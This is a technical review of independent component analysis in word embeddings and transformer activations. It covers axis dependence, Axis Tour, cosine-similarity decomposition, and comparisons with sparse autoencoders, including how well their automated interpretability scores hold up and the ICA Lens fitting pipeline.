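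A high CKA doesn't guarantee that ICA would find shared axes in these models. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a few directions with high variance can dominate the measure, whereas whitening gives every direction equal weight. Two models could therefore have a high CKA while most of their whitened directions have little in common. Some directions may also be specific to one language. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) links some ICA components of multilingual text-embedding models to vocabulary about a particular language or country. Running ICA separately on two of the single-language models and matching the axes on translated sentences would show how much of the shared shape consists of shared axes.

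## Relations between axes: remaining dependence, ordering and cosine similarity

The axes that ICA finds in word embeddings are not fully independent, because a word's value on one axis can give information about its value on another. For example, an axis for Greek words and an axis for goddesses have many words in common. ICA finds the rotation that makes the coordinates most independent, but they can be fully independent only if the data are a linear mix of independent sources. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001) remark in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* that estimated components are "often not at all independent". They also argue that the remaining dependence is informative, and later researchers have used it to map how the axes of word embeddings relate to each other.

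### Uncorrelated axes that share words

ICA forces its components to be uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other in other ways. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe one case, in which two components tend to be far from zero at the same time. Suppose sᵢ = zᵢσ and sⱼ = zⱼσ, where zᵢ and zⱼ have mean zero and variance one, σ is a random factor that scales both, and all three are independent. Then sᵢ and sⱼ are uncorrelated. But both are likely to be far from zero when σ is large, so their squares have a positive covariance, equal to the variance of σ².

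Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, looked for this pattern in 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings of the 253,854 distinct words in text8. They call their measure, E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²), the higher-order correlation. It is the average over all words of the squared value on one axis times the squared value on the other. Each component has an average square of 1, so the measure equals 1 if the two components are independent.

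Here is an invented example with 30 words:

| Words | Number | Greek axis | Goddess axis | Product | Product of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek goddesses, like "hera" | 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 625 |
| Other Greek words, like "athens" | 3 | 6 | −2 | −12 | 144 |
| Other goddesses, like "freyja" | 3 | −2 | 6 | −12 | 144 |
| Unrelated words | 22 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Both axes have mean zero, and the products add up to 50 − 36 − 36 + 22 = 0, so the axes are uncorrelated. The products of squares average 71.2. Dividing this average by the square of the variance, 6.4², rescales both axes to variance one and gives a higher-order correlation of 1.74.

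In this example, 40% of the total comes from words that belong to only one of the topics, because squaring removes the minus signs. A high value can also occur when words that are strong on one axis are strongly negative on the other. But in the real embeddings, the words that contribute most to the Greek and goddess pair are "demeter", "hephaestus", "hestia" and "hera", which fit both topics.

| Top words of the two axes | Higher-order correlation |
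|---|---|
| "dna" and "acid" | 2.32 |
| "blood" and "disorder" | 2.12 |
| "greek" and "goddess" | 2.00 |
| "dishes" and "beer" | 1.93 |
| "dishes" and "statesman" | 0.99 |
| "cpu" and "population" | 0.98 |

A few extreme words don't explain the high values here, although they could inflate an average of fourth-order products. In the "dna" and "acid" pair, the six words that contribute most, led by "ribose" and "deoxyribose", together account for only 0.07 of the 2.32.

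The value 1 isn't always the right baseline, though. Words with long vectors tend to have large squared values on many axes at once, which can raise the measure even for unrelated topics. For an axis about international organizations, the partner with the value closest to 1 was an axis of actors and footballers, at 1.07. Comparing pairs with each other is safer than reading every value above 1 as a link in meaning.

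Higher-order correlations are also closely related to heavy tails. They are the averages, over words, of the products of squared coordinates that varimax minimizes, so a rotation lowers their total exactly when it raises the total kurtosis. FastICA with log-cosh has a similar effect, so the high values that Oyama and colleagues found remain after a search that already tends to reduce them.

To test whether the measure tracks meaning, they asked GPT-4o mini to compare lists of five top words. For each of the 100 most skewed axes, they gave it two pairs of lists: the axis's list with that of its most correlated partner, and the axis's list with that of a random axis among the 30% least correlated. GPT-4o mini chose the correlated pair as more closely related in 69% of cases, the other pair in 27%, and neither in the rest. With the fifth most correlated partner, the first two figures were 56.5%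 and 40.5%.

The first result is clear, but the second could be due to chance. Each percentage is based on 200 answers, two for each of the 100 axes, with the lists swapped the second time. If the two answers usually agree, the standard error of the 16-point gap is almost 10 points. So an axis may have only a few partners that are recognizably related to it.

### A tree of related axes

Three hundred axes form 44,850 pairs, too many to inspect one by one. Oyama and colleagues therefore drew a maximum spanning tree of the 150 axes with the best intruder scores. The tree connects these axes with the fewest possible links, 149, chosen to make the sum of their higher-order correlations as large as possible. To build such a tree, one goes through the pairs from the highest correlation to the lowest and links each pair unless a chain of links already connects the two axes.

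Neighboring axes in the tree often have related meanings. One branch joins axes whose top words are "license", "windows" and "cpu", and another joins "spacecraft", "aircraft" and "ship". The "dna" axis is linked to axes for acids, blood and evolution, and the "greek" axis to axes for Roman names, goddesses and archaeology. Because the tree must connect all its axes without loops, it includes some weak links and leaves out some strong ones. It also covers only the more readable half of the axes.

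Oyama and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on anyone interpreting the tree. They built a tree from all 300 axes, divided it into clusters, and averaged the axes in each cluster to get shorter vectors. With ten clusters, the average correlation with human ratings of word similarity was 0.18, compared with 0.12 for random clusters of the same axes. With 100 clusters, the advantage was small (0.31 against 0.29). When they applied the same procedure to principal components, the results were hardly better than with random clusters, whatever the number of clusters, so the useful groupings seem to depend on ICA's rotation.

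### Axis Tour: putting the axes in order

ICA leaves the order of its components open, and sorting them by skewness puts unrelated topics side by side. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2024), in *Axis Tour*, instead arrange the axes so that neighbors are close in meaning:

1. Scale each word's vector to length one.
2. Represent each axis by the average vector of its top 100 words.
3. Find the closed loop through all the axes that makes the sum of cosine similarities between neighbors as large as possible. This is the traveling salesman problem, with axes as cities and one minus the cosine as the distance.
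4. Cut the loop at its weakest link to get a first and a last axis.

A standard solver ordered the axes of 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings of 400,000 words in about a second. In one part of the resulting order, consecutive axes correspond to colors, light, space, airplanes, ships, storms, weather, landscapes and plants. In another, they correspond to soccer, golf, tennis, scores, American football, basketball and baseball.

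The average cosine similarity between neighboring axes in the tour was 0.244, compared with 0.017 when the axes were sorted by skewness. This mostly shows that the solver worked, since the method maximizes that average. Better evidence comes from a test with four GPT models. Each was given the top ten words of each axis and asked whether the next axis in the tour or the next one by skewness was more closely related. All four chose the next axis in the tour more often.

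A single line can't preserve every relation, so related axes may be far apart. The order also depends on how many top words represent each axis. With only one word per axis, an axis of words about women ended up next to axes for awards and films, because its top word was "actress".

Yamagiwa and colleagues also used the order to shorten the vectors. To get 20 dimensions, they cut the sequence of 300 axes into 20 runs of 15 and merged each run into one coordinate, a weighted sum. The weights are proportional to the cube root of skewness, so more skewed axes count somewhat more. They compared this method with PCA, keeping the 20 components with the highest variance, and with plain ICA, keeping the 20 most skewed axes. The table shows average scores on 30 sets of analogies, eight sets of word similarity ratings and six tasks that sort words into categories.

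| Task | Dimensions | PCA | Plain ICA | Axis Tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 20 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Analogies | 100 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Similarity | 5 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Similarity | 20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Similarity | 100 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Categories | 20 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Categories | 100 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Axis Tour has a large advantage on word similarity at low dimensions, but little or none on analogies. The comparison favors Axis Tour because it merges all 300 axes, while the other two methods discard most of theirs. When Yamagiwa and colleagues merged runs of axes ordered by skewness or at random, both versions beat PCA on word similarity. Merging in random order did slightly better than Axis Tour on analogies with 50 and 100 dimensions. Part of the gain in the table therefore comes from merging itself. Axis Tour matched or beat these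 versions in most other cases, so its order does seem to help.

### Cosine similarity as a sum over axes

With readable axes, we can also ask why two words are similar. In their paper on cosine similarity, Yamagiwa and colleagues again scale each word's vector to length one. The cosine similarity of two words is then the product of their values on each axis, summed over all 300 axes.

Their main example is "ultraviolet" and "light" in GloVe, which have a cosine similarity of 0.485:

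| Axis | ultraviolet | light | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [spectrum] | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.296 |
| [chemistry] | 0.265 | 0.114 | 0.030 |
| [function words] | 0.06 | 0.379 | 0.022 |
| [boxing] | 0.06 | 0.230 | 0.014 |
| 296 other axes | | | 0.123 |
| Sum | | | 0.485 |

The [spectrum] axis alone accounts for 61% of the similarity. With PCA the sum is the same, but the largest product is only 0.024, so no single component explains much of it. "Light" probably has a high value on [boxing] because of weight classes such as light heavyweight. "Ultraviolet" is almost unrelated to that meaning, so the product on that axis is small.

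Yamagiwa and colleagues decide which values are large enough to count by comparing them with the values expected by chance. If a unit vector points in a random direction in d dimensions, its value on any axis is approximately normal with mean zero and variance 1/d. For d = 300 the standard deviation is 0.058, so the value of 0.535 for "ultraviolet" on [spectrum] is more than nine standard deviations above zero.

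If two such values are independent, their product z has the density (d/π)K₀(d|z|), where K₀ is a modified Bessel function. This density has a sharp peak at zero and a standard deviation of 1/d, or 0.0033. The p-value is the probability of a product at least as large as the observed one. Because there are 300 axes to choose from, each p-value is multiplied by 300 (the Bonferroni correction), and an axis is accepted if the result is below 0.05. This correction is valid even if some dependence between the axes remains.

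To be significant, a single value must exceed about 0.21 and a product about 0.022. For the pair, [spectrum] and [chemistry] are significant, while [function words] narrowly misses with a corrected p-value of 0.0507. [chemistry] is not significant for "light" alone, an inconsistency that Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge.

The evidence for the test is that the observed values and products closely follow the theoretical curves. One of these checks is almost guaranteed to pass, because the squares of a word's 300 values add up to one and so average 1/300 whatever the shape of the distribution. The p-values depend on the far tails, where the normal curve can't be right for real words because ICA selects axes with heavy tails. The curve describes a word unrelated to an axis, so it is a reasonable basis for a cutoff, but p-values like 10⁻⁴⁰ shouldn't be taken literally.

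A product can also be significant when its axis has no clear relation to the words. In GPT-2, two words from a sentence about the ultraviolet light in tanning salons have a cosine similarity of 0.576. An axis for light contributes 0.186 and one for chemical elements 0.089, but an axis that Yamagiwa and colleagues label [occupations] also passes the significance test easily, with 0.018. In Pythia-160m, the same two words have a similarity of 0.699, of which the axis for light contributes 0.388. The explanation for why two words are similar therefore depends on the model. It also applies only to centered and whitened vectors, whose cosine similarities differ from those of the original embeddings.

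### Independence or sparsity?

If the components aren't independent, ICA may work for another reason. Brain researchers debated this before it came up for word embeddings. They use ICA to split functional MRI scans, which record activity at many points in the brain over time, into a few maps of regions that are active together. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that the two most popular algorithms, FastICA and Infomax, work because the maps are sparse, meaning that each covers only a small part of the brain.

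Their simulations used two images of 100 by 100 pixels, each with an active rectangle of high random values on a background of low ones. The algorithms had to recover the two images from two mixtures of them. Moving one rectangle changed how much the two overlapped. When the rectangles cover 15% and 20% of the image, the images are independent if the overlap covers 3%, the product of the two shares.

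In one version, both algorithms failed at this overlap but succeeded when the rectangles didn't touch, although the images were then dependent. With small rectangles, covering 4% and 5%, the algorithms succeeded at every overlap. Daubechies and colleagues also scanned three people who watched flashing wedges that overlapped to varying degrees. Independence had little effect on how well the algorithms recovered the two activity maps. It usually helped to make the maps sparser by including more of the inactive brain in the analysis.

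Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the algorithms failed for a simpler reason, which was that their settings did not match the distribution of the sources. A source in ICA is the whole image, including the background. For the medium and large rectangles, the values had two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero, but the settings assumed one peak and heavy tails. Calhoun and colleagues repeated the simulation with sources that were always independent and added two algorithms: Infomax with a setting for light tails, and ICA-EBM, which adapts to the shape of the distribution. The table shows the separation errors, where 0 is perfect and they count anything below 0.1 as good.

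| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the sources | FastICA | Infomax (heavy tails) | Infomax (light tails) | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

FastICA did best when the active area was very large, which is the opposite of sparse as Daubechies and colleagues had defined it. This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because an image that is active almost everywhere is sparse in another sense, with most pixels close to a typical value and a few background pixels far from it. Calhoun and colleagues point out that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. The large rectangles are a better counterexample, because they cover about half of the image, which isn't sparse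 in any ordinary sense, and two of the algorithms still separated them well.

The reply explains the failures convincingly, but it doesn't show that success requires independence, since all the sources in the new simulation were independent. Calhoun and colleagues agree that ICA can separate somewhat dependent sources and say that this was already well known, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. ICA in general looks for non-Gaussian directions, which are also the least dependent directions that a rotation can produce. With the usual settings, FastICA works best when the sources have heavy tails, and it can find such sources even if they are dependent.

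Word embeddings fit this description, with heavy-tailed axes that are readable even when they are clearly dependent. But forcing related topics to be uncorrelated can also shift words on axes for topics they don't belong to. In the invented example with 30 words, being Greek moves a word by 7 on the Greek axis and by −1 on the goddess axis, and being a goddess has the same effects with the axes swapped. "Athens" therefore has a value of −2 on the goddess axis, while an unrelated word like "bicycle" has −1. "Athens" is no less like a goddess than "bicycle" is, and its value is lower only to offset the overlap between the two topics. A small negative value on an ICA axis may therefore carry no information about the word's meaning.

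## ICA as a baseline for the first language-model sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used ICA as a baseline for some of the first SAEs trained on language models. It compared SAE features with ICA components, principal components, random directions and raw coordinates. The SAE features scored highest overall, followed by the ICA components.

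The models were Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open transformers whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. The comparison with ICA covered all six layers of Pythia-70M. Each SAE in the comparison had 1,024 features, twice the number of residual stream dimensions, and used the same matrix for its encoder and decoder.

### How a language model scores a feature

Reading examples for every feature takes too long, so Cunningham and colleagues used automated interpretability scoring, which OpenAI researchers had introduced for single neurons:

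1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and record the feature's value at every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest values, and ask it to describe what activates the feature.
3. Give GPT-3.5 this description and ten other fragments, five with high values and five random ones, and ask it to predict the value at each token.
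4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual values over these 640 tokens. This is the feature's score.

The first five SAE features in layer 1 give an idea of the scale:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, some names and nouns | 0.57 |
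| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

A low score can result from a poor description rather than an uninterpretable feature, and Paulo and Belrose criticize such scores for not separating the two. In *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, an earlier post from the same project, GPT-4 described one feature as responding to the dollar sign, and that description scored 0.38. But the feature also responded to "£" and "€", so a broader description would probably have scored higher.

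Mixing top and random fragments can also make a score too high. Suppose a feature has the values 8, 10, 8, 10 in a top fragment and 0, 2, 0, 2 in a random one, while the predictions are 10, 10, 8, 8 and 2, 2, 0, 0. The correlation within each fragment is zero, but over both fragments together it is 0.94. Something similar happened in the earlier post, where some raw coordinates of the residual stream stayed high throughout passages full of numbers. A description like "numeric values" could pick out those passages without predicting how the values varied within them. SAE features did no better than raw coordinates on the combined score, but they did better on top fragments alone and on random fragments alone.

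### The scores by layer

Cunningham and colleagues plotted the scores by layer without giving exact values. Each average covers 150 features. SAE features score clearly higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the gap shrinks with depth. In layer 4, the second to last, they match ICA, and in the last layer they are barely better than the alternatives. The raw coordinates of the residual stream are no more interpretable than random directions. Scores from random fragments alone are much lower for every method, but SAE features still score highest, especially in the early layers.

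The decline with depth may come more from the scoring than from the features. The scoring gives GPT-4 only the text that activates a feature, but late features are often easier to understand from what they make the model predict. For example, one feature in the last layer promotes closing parentheses. The same problem would affect ICA components in late layers.

A second test compared SAEs with PCA but not ICA. Pythia-410M had to complete sentences such as one in which Alice gives a snack to someone named earlier. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the values of selected features with their values from a sentence with a different name, then measured how close the model's predictions came to those for that other sentence. Changing the predictions by the same amount took fewer replacements and smaller edits with SAE features than with principal components. But the SAE edits couldn't fully match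 the other sentence's predictions, because SAEs lose information, unlike a full set of principal or independent components. When the team replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that SAE features with heavier tails tend to score slightly higher. Their text gives correlations with the score of 0.24 for kurtosis and 0.19 for skewness, while their table gives 0.15 and 0.20. Even the highest correlation explains only about 6% of the variation in scores. They suggest that this link is why ICA beat the other baselines, since interference from other features should be roughly normally distributed. However, an SAE feature is zero on most tokens, so its kurtosis depends heavily on how rarely it is active, and the link may partly reflect that rarity.

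### Was the ICA baseline fair?

Cunningham and colleagues fitted ICA with FastICA from the Python library scikit-learn because they found no working GPU version. It was slow, so they used only about 4 million activations for the residual stream, compared with 5 to 50 million for the SAEs. In a comment on the forum version, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, one of the researchers wrote that the SAEs had 10 to 50 times more data, a larger difference than the paper reports. The researcher also conceded that ICA with more data might beat their baseline.

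More data might not have helped much in the residual stream. Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA could succeed on photographs with about d² samples, where d is the number of dimensions, and the 4 million samples used for the 512-dimensional residual stream are about 15 times d². More data might have helped in the MLPs, the parts of each layer that contain the neurons. Pythia-70M has 2,048 neurons per MLP, so d² is 4.2 million, but the sparse autoencoder team used only about 1 million activations. In their earlier post, they found ICA no better than single neurons, but they had used only 65,000 activations, so that result is weak evidence about ICA.

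The paper doesn't state how many ICA components the team fitted. The number can't have been more than 512 in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, half the number of SAE features. The difference probably doesn't explain why the SAE scored higher, since SAEs with fewer features than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones.

The paper also does not state whether FastICA converged. Before Liu and Han improved the procedure, it converged on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers when they ran it on a million activations. If it also failed to converge on Pythia, some of the components that GPT-4 described were still mixtures.

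The sign of the components could matter even more. The scoring method takes values from 0 to 10, but an ICA component has positive and negative values, and which end is positive is arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a PCA direction as active on only one side of zero, and they don't mention flipping ICA components so that the longer tail is positive. Musil and Mareček found that most word2vec components have only one meaningful end. If that also holds for Pythia, and Cunningham and colleagues kept the arbitrary signs, about half of the ICA features they scored were meaningless ends.

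If those ends scored no better than random directions, the meaningful ends must have exceeded random directions by twice as much as the ICA average did. In layer 4, where the ICA and SAE averages are level, the meaningful ends would also have scored higher than the SAE features. Rescoring the components with each one's longer tail made positive would settle the question.

The team did check whether the lack of a threshold to remove weak, noisy values also put ICA at a disadvantage. They repeated the test allowing only a fixed number of ICA or PCA directions to be active at each token, equal to the average number of active SAE features. This removed only a small part of the SAE's lead. Thresholds alone therefore do not explain the SAE's advantage in the early layers, although a better ICA fit might have reduced it.

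### Readable features in random transformers

A high score shows that a language model can describe when a feature is active. It doesn't show that the transformer learned the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each:

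- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place.

As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of "the" had unrelated vectors.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters describe them. They then gave the same model passages with some tokens marked and had it judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

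In the largest model, the average scores for the trained and random versions overlap, while the control's average is close to 0.5. Scores for 16 randomly chosen features of the trained model range from 0.63 to 0.99.

The likely reason is that a random transformer still processes the same token in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for a single token, such as "trainers", "small" or "tasks", which is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. This spread stays low in the random models but grows with depth in the trained ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things.

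The score alone can't separate these kinds of feature. In the trained model, a layer 16 feature for house numbers in addresses has an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96. A layer 0 feature also scores 0.96, but its entropy is only 0.009, and its examples are all names like "Kreber" and "Kreiger". Llama described it as words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition, so a wrong description can get a high score.

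These findings have limited bearing on the 2023 comparison, which used Pythia-70M. In that model, features from the random versions scored lower than those from the trained one, and the gap narrowed only in larger models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

Heap and colleagues didn't test ICA, but it probably has the same weakness. A frequent token in a random transformer would produce many similar activations, which could create a heavy-tailed axis, as repeated rows could in the text8 vectors. Readable ICA axes in a large model are therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned unless the same procedure finds fewer of them in a random copy.

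### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began by testing SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. All four found mainly the most common features. ICA could have found at most 100 directions in this space, or 3% of the total.

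For real activations there is no such answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues made parts of the SAE random and checked how much worse it became. They used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2,304 dimensions, and SAEs with 73,728 features. They restricted the SAEs in three ways:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random and never change.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can change but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
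- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows the results for one SAE design. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a property of a text, such as its topic, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

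| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines matches the trained SAE on both probing and editing. Across all models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, even with only three runs of each.

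The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. For comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a vector constrained this way has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, but it can still align substantially with one.

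The frozen decoder is also a limited test of interpretability, because its encoder can still learn which texts activate each feature, and the interpretability score depends only on those texts. The frozen encoder is a stricter test, and there the frozen SAE did not match the trained one. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, compared with an average of 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing. This agrees with the earlier post from Cunningham's project, in which adding thresholds to random directions hardly improved their scores.

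The probing result is harder to dismiss because even the frozen encoder comes within 0.08 of the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, arguing that among tens of thousands of features, a few will track almost any concept by chance. Such chance matches are much less likely with ICA, which can find at most 2,304 components in this layer, one for every 32 SAE features.

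## Fitting ICA to transformer layers: the ICA Lens pipeline and what it recovers

Liu and Han argue that researchers have underestimated ICA because standard software is unreliable on language model activations. Cunningham and colleagues used such software for their baseline. Liu and Han's toolkit, ICA Lens, adapts FastICA to transformer layers and adds an interactive viewer for inspecting the components.

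They applied it to three open models: GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and 768 dimensions; Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions; and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they took residual-stream activations at one million token positions. The text came from Pile-10k, a set of 10,000 documents from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. They also ran ICA on each model's static token embeddings.

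### Why standard FastICA fails on many layers

One obstacle to fitting ICA is that, at a small number of tokens, a few coordinates of the activations exceed the usual scale by several orders of magnitude. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied these massive activations in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks (each transformer layer has two) add these values to the residual stream, and they stay there until blocks near the end cancel them. In Llama 2 7B they appear at block 4 and disappear at block 62 of 64, so nearly every layer contains them.

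As a rough example, suppose one token in 1,000 has a value of 1,000 along some direction, while the other tokens have values around 1. The variance is then about 1,000, almost all of it due to the rare tokens. Whitening divides by the standard deviation, about 32, which puts the rare tokens at about 32 and the others at about 0.03. The excess kurtosis along this direction is close to 1,000, so FastICA will tend to select it, even though it only separates a few odd tokens from the rest.

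The other obstacle is that some components never settle. FastICA stops only when an update leaves every component's direction almost unchanged. Liu and Han required the cosine between each old and new direction, ignoring the sign, to be within 0.0001 of 1, so no direction could turn by more than about 0.8 degrees. With 768 components, a single one that keeps swinging back and forth is enough to stop the whole layer's fit from converging.

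Nearly Gaussian directions are a likely cause. For exactly Gaussian data, the two terms in the FastICA update cancel and leave only sampling noise, which rescaling to length one magnifies. A component among nearly Gaussian directions can therefore keep changing direction. It can also disturb the other components, because the algorithm makes all directions perpendicular again after every update.

### Scaling, a looser stopping rule and fewer components

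Liu and Han made three changes:

1. They scale every activation to length one before centering and whitening, so a massive activation is no longer than any other.
2. If some components still haven't settled when the iterations run out, they accept the layer as long as 95% have. They keep the remaining components but flag them as unstable.
3. If the layer fails this test too, they halve the number of components and try again, stopping at a minimum of 16.

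The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed with the full 768 components and a million activations.

| Activations | All components settled | At least 95% settled |
|---|---|---|
| Original length | 2 | 6 |
| Scaled to length one | 8 | 10 |

Scaling alone raises the yield from 2 layers to 8, and the looser rule then raises it to 10. The last two layers needed fewer components.

Scaling discards the length of each activation, but the model mostly does this itself. In Llama-style transformers, every block first divides its input by the input's length, and GPT-2 does something similar after subtracting the mean. Two activations that differ only in length therefore become the same input after normalization. Length still matters because the block adds its output to the unscaled activation, and the same output changes the direction of a longer vector less. Massive activations remain unusual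 after scaling. Sun and colleagues found that normalization turns them into nearly constant vectors, so they should form a tight cluster that ICA may still assign a component to.

Convergence also doesn't prove that the components are real. With only 1,000 activations, nine scaled GPT-2 layers passed the strict test, compared with eight with a million. With so few points in 768 dimensions, ICA can find spikes in pure noise, and evidently it can converge on them. A component from a run that converged also may not reappear in another run, as Li and colleagues' reruns on word vectors showed.

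Halving the number of components may discard information. Liu and Han report that many layers converged at full size, but most of Gemma's apparently did not. Their later audit sampled 32 components from Gemma's layers 7 to 24, and every one is numbered below 576, a quarter of the full 2,304. This would be practically impossible if those layers had full sets. Standard FastICA software reduces the number of components by keeping only the largest principal components before the search. If ICA Lens does the same, the results omit anything these layers encode in low-variance directions.

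The downloadable versions differ from those in the study. *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* lists 768 components for each of the 12 layers, fitted on about 5.5 million tokens with 20 iterations per layer. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* lists 2,304 components for each of the 26 layers, fitted on one million tokens with 50 iterations per layer. Because the iteration count is the same for every layer in a model, the fits appear to have run for a preset number of iterations instead of until the components settled. In the study, GPT-2 took 2,741 iterations, or about 228 per layer, so some of the released components may be less settled than the published ones. The new Gemma fit also leaves out the marker at the start of each text, where massive activations are common.

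Memory limits the method on larger models. A million Gemma activations take about 9 gigabytes at standard precision, and the software loads them all at once. *Future projects*, a page on the toolkit's website, describes this as a limitation for models with 27 billion parameters or more. Liu has since released a fit for Qwen 3.5 9B Base.

### Reading scores and writing directions

Fitting ICA to a layer produces two maps. The reading map R turns a scaled and centered activation x into component scores, s = Rx. The writing map W turns scores back into an activation, x = Ws. W is normally the inverse of R. If there are fewer components than dimensions, W is instead the pseudoinverse of R (the nearest substitute for an inverse), and the rebuilt activation is only approximate.

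Each component therefore has two directions, a reading direction (a row of R) used to measure it and a writing direction (a column of W) along which it adds to the activation. These generally differ. Suppose one source adds to the activation along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), so that the activation is (s₁ + 0.6s₂, 0.8s₂). The reading direction for the first source is (1, −0.75), because its inner product with the activation is s₁ + 0.6s₂ − 0.6s₂ = s₁. Measuring the first source with its writing direction, (1, 0), gives s₁ + 0.6s₂, which includes interference from the second source.

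This interference makes a source look more Gaussian than it is. If the two sources are independent and each is on for 1% of tokens, each has an excess kurtosis of 95, but s₁ + 0.6s₂ has only 58. An SAE's encoder and decoder directions can differ in the same way.

### How heavy the tails are

To check that ICA had found unusually non-Gaussian directions, Liu and Han projected each layer's scaled activations onto three sets of directions and computed the excess kurtosis of each projection. The sets were 32,768 random directions, the decoder directions of public SAEs, and ICA's reading directions. In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE decoder directions had clearly heavier tails, and ICA directions typically had the heaviest.

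Liu and Han plotted these results without giving exact values, but their audit lists the excess kurtosis of 150 randomly sampled components. The medians are 23.5 for GPT-2, 17 for Gemma and 22 for Qwen, not far from the 30.1 that Yamagiwa and colleagues found for English fastText vectors.

ICA searches for heavy tails, so it was bound to find heavier ones than random directions have. But a search through noise wouldn't find tails this heavy. In a million points of Gaussian noise, an axis pointing straight at one of the points would have an excess kurtosis of only about 0.6 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 5.3 in Gemma's 2,304.

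The comparison with SAEs is less fair because it uses decoder directions to read activations. The example with two sources shows that a decoder direction can be exactly right and still give a blurred reading, whereas the ICA directions are fitted for reading. The projection also leaves out the SAE's threshold, and the scaled activations may not match the public SAEs' training data.

Measuring the encoder's output instead would probably reverse the ranking. A feature that is on for 0.1% of tokens, always with the same strength, has an excess kurtosis of about 1,000. That mostly reflects how rare the feature is, so it wouldn't show that SAE features are better either. A fairer test would compare ICA's reading directions with the SAE's encoder directions before the threshold, or compare the writing directions of both.

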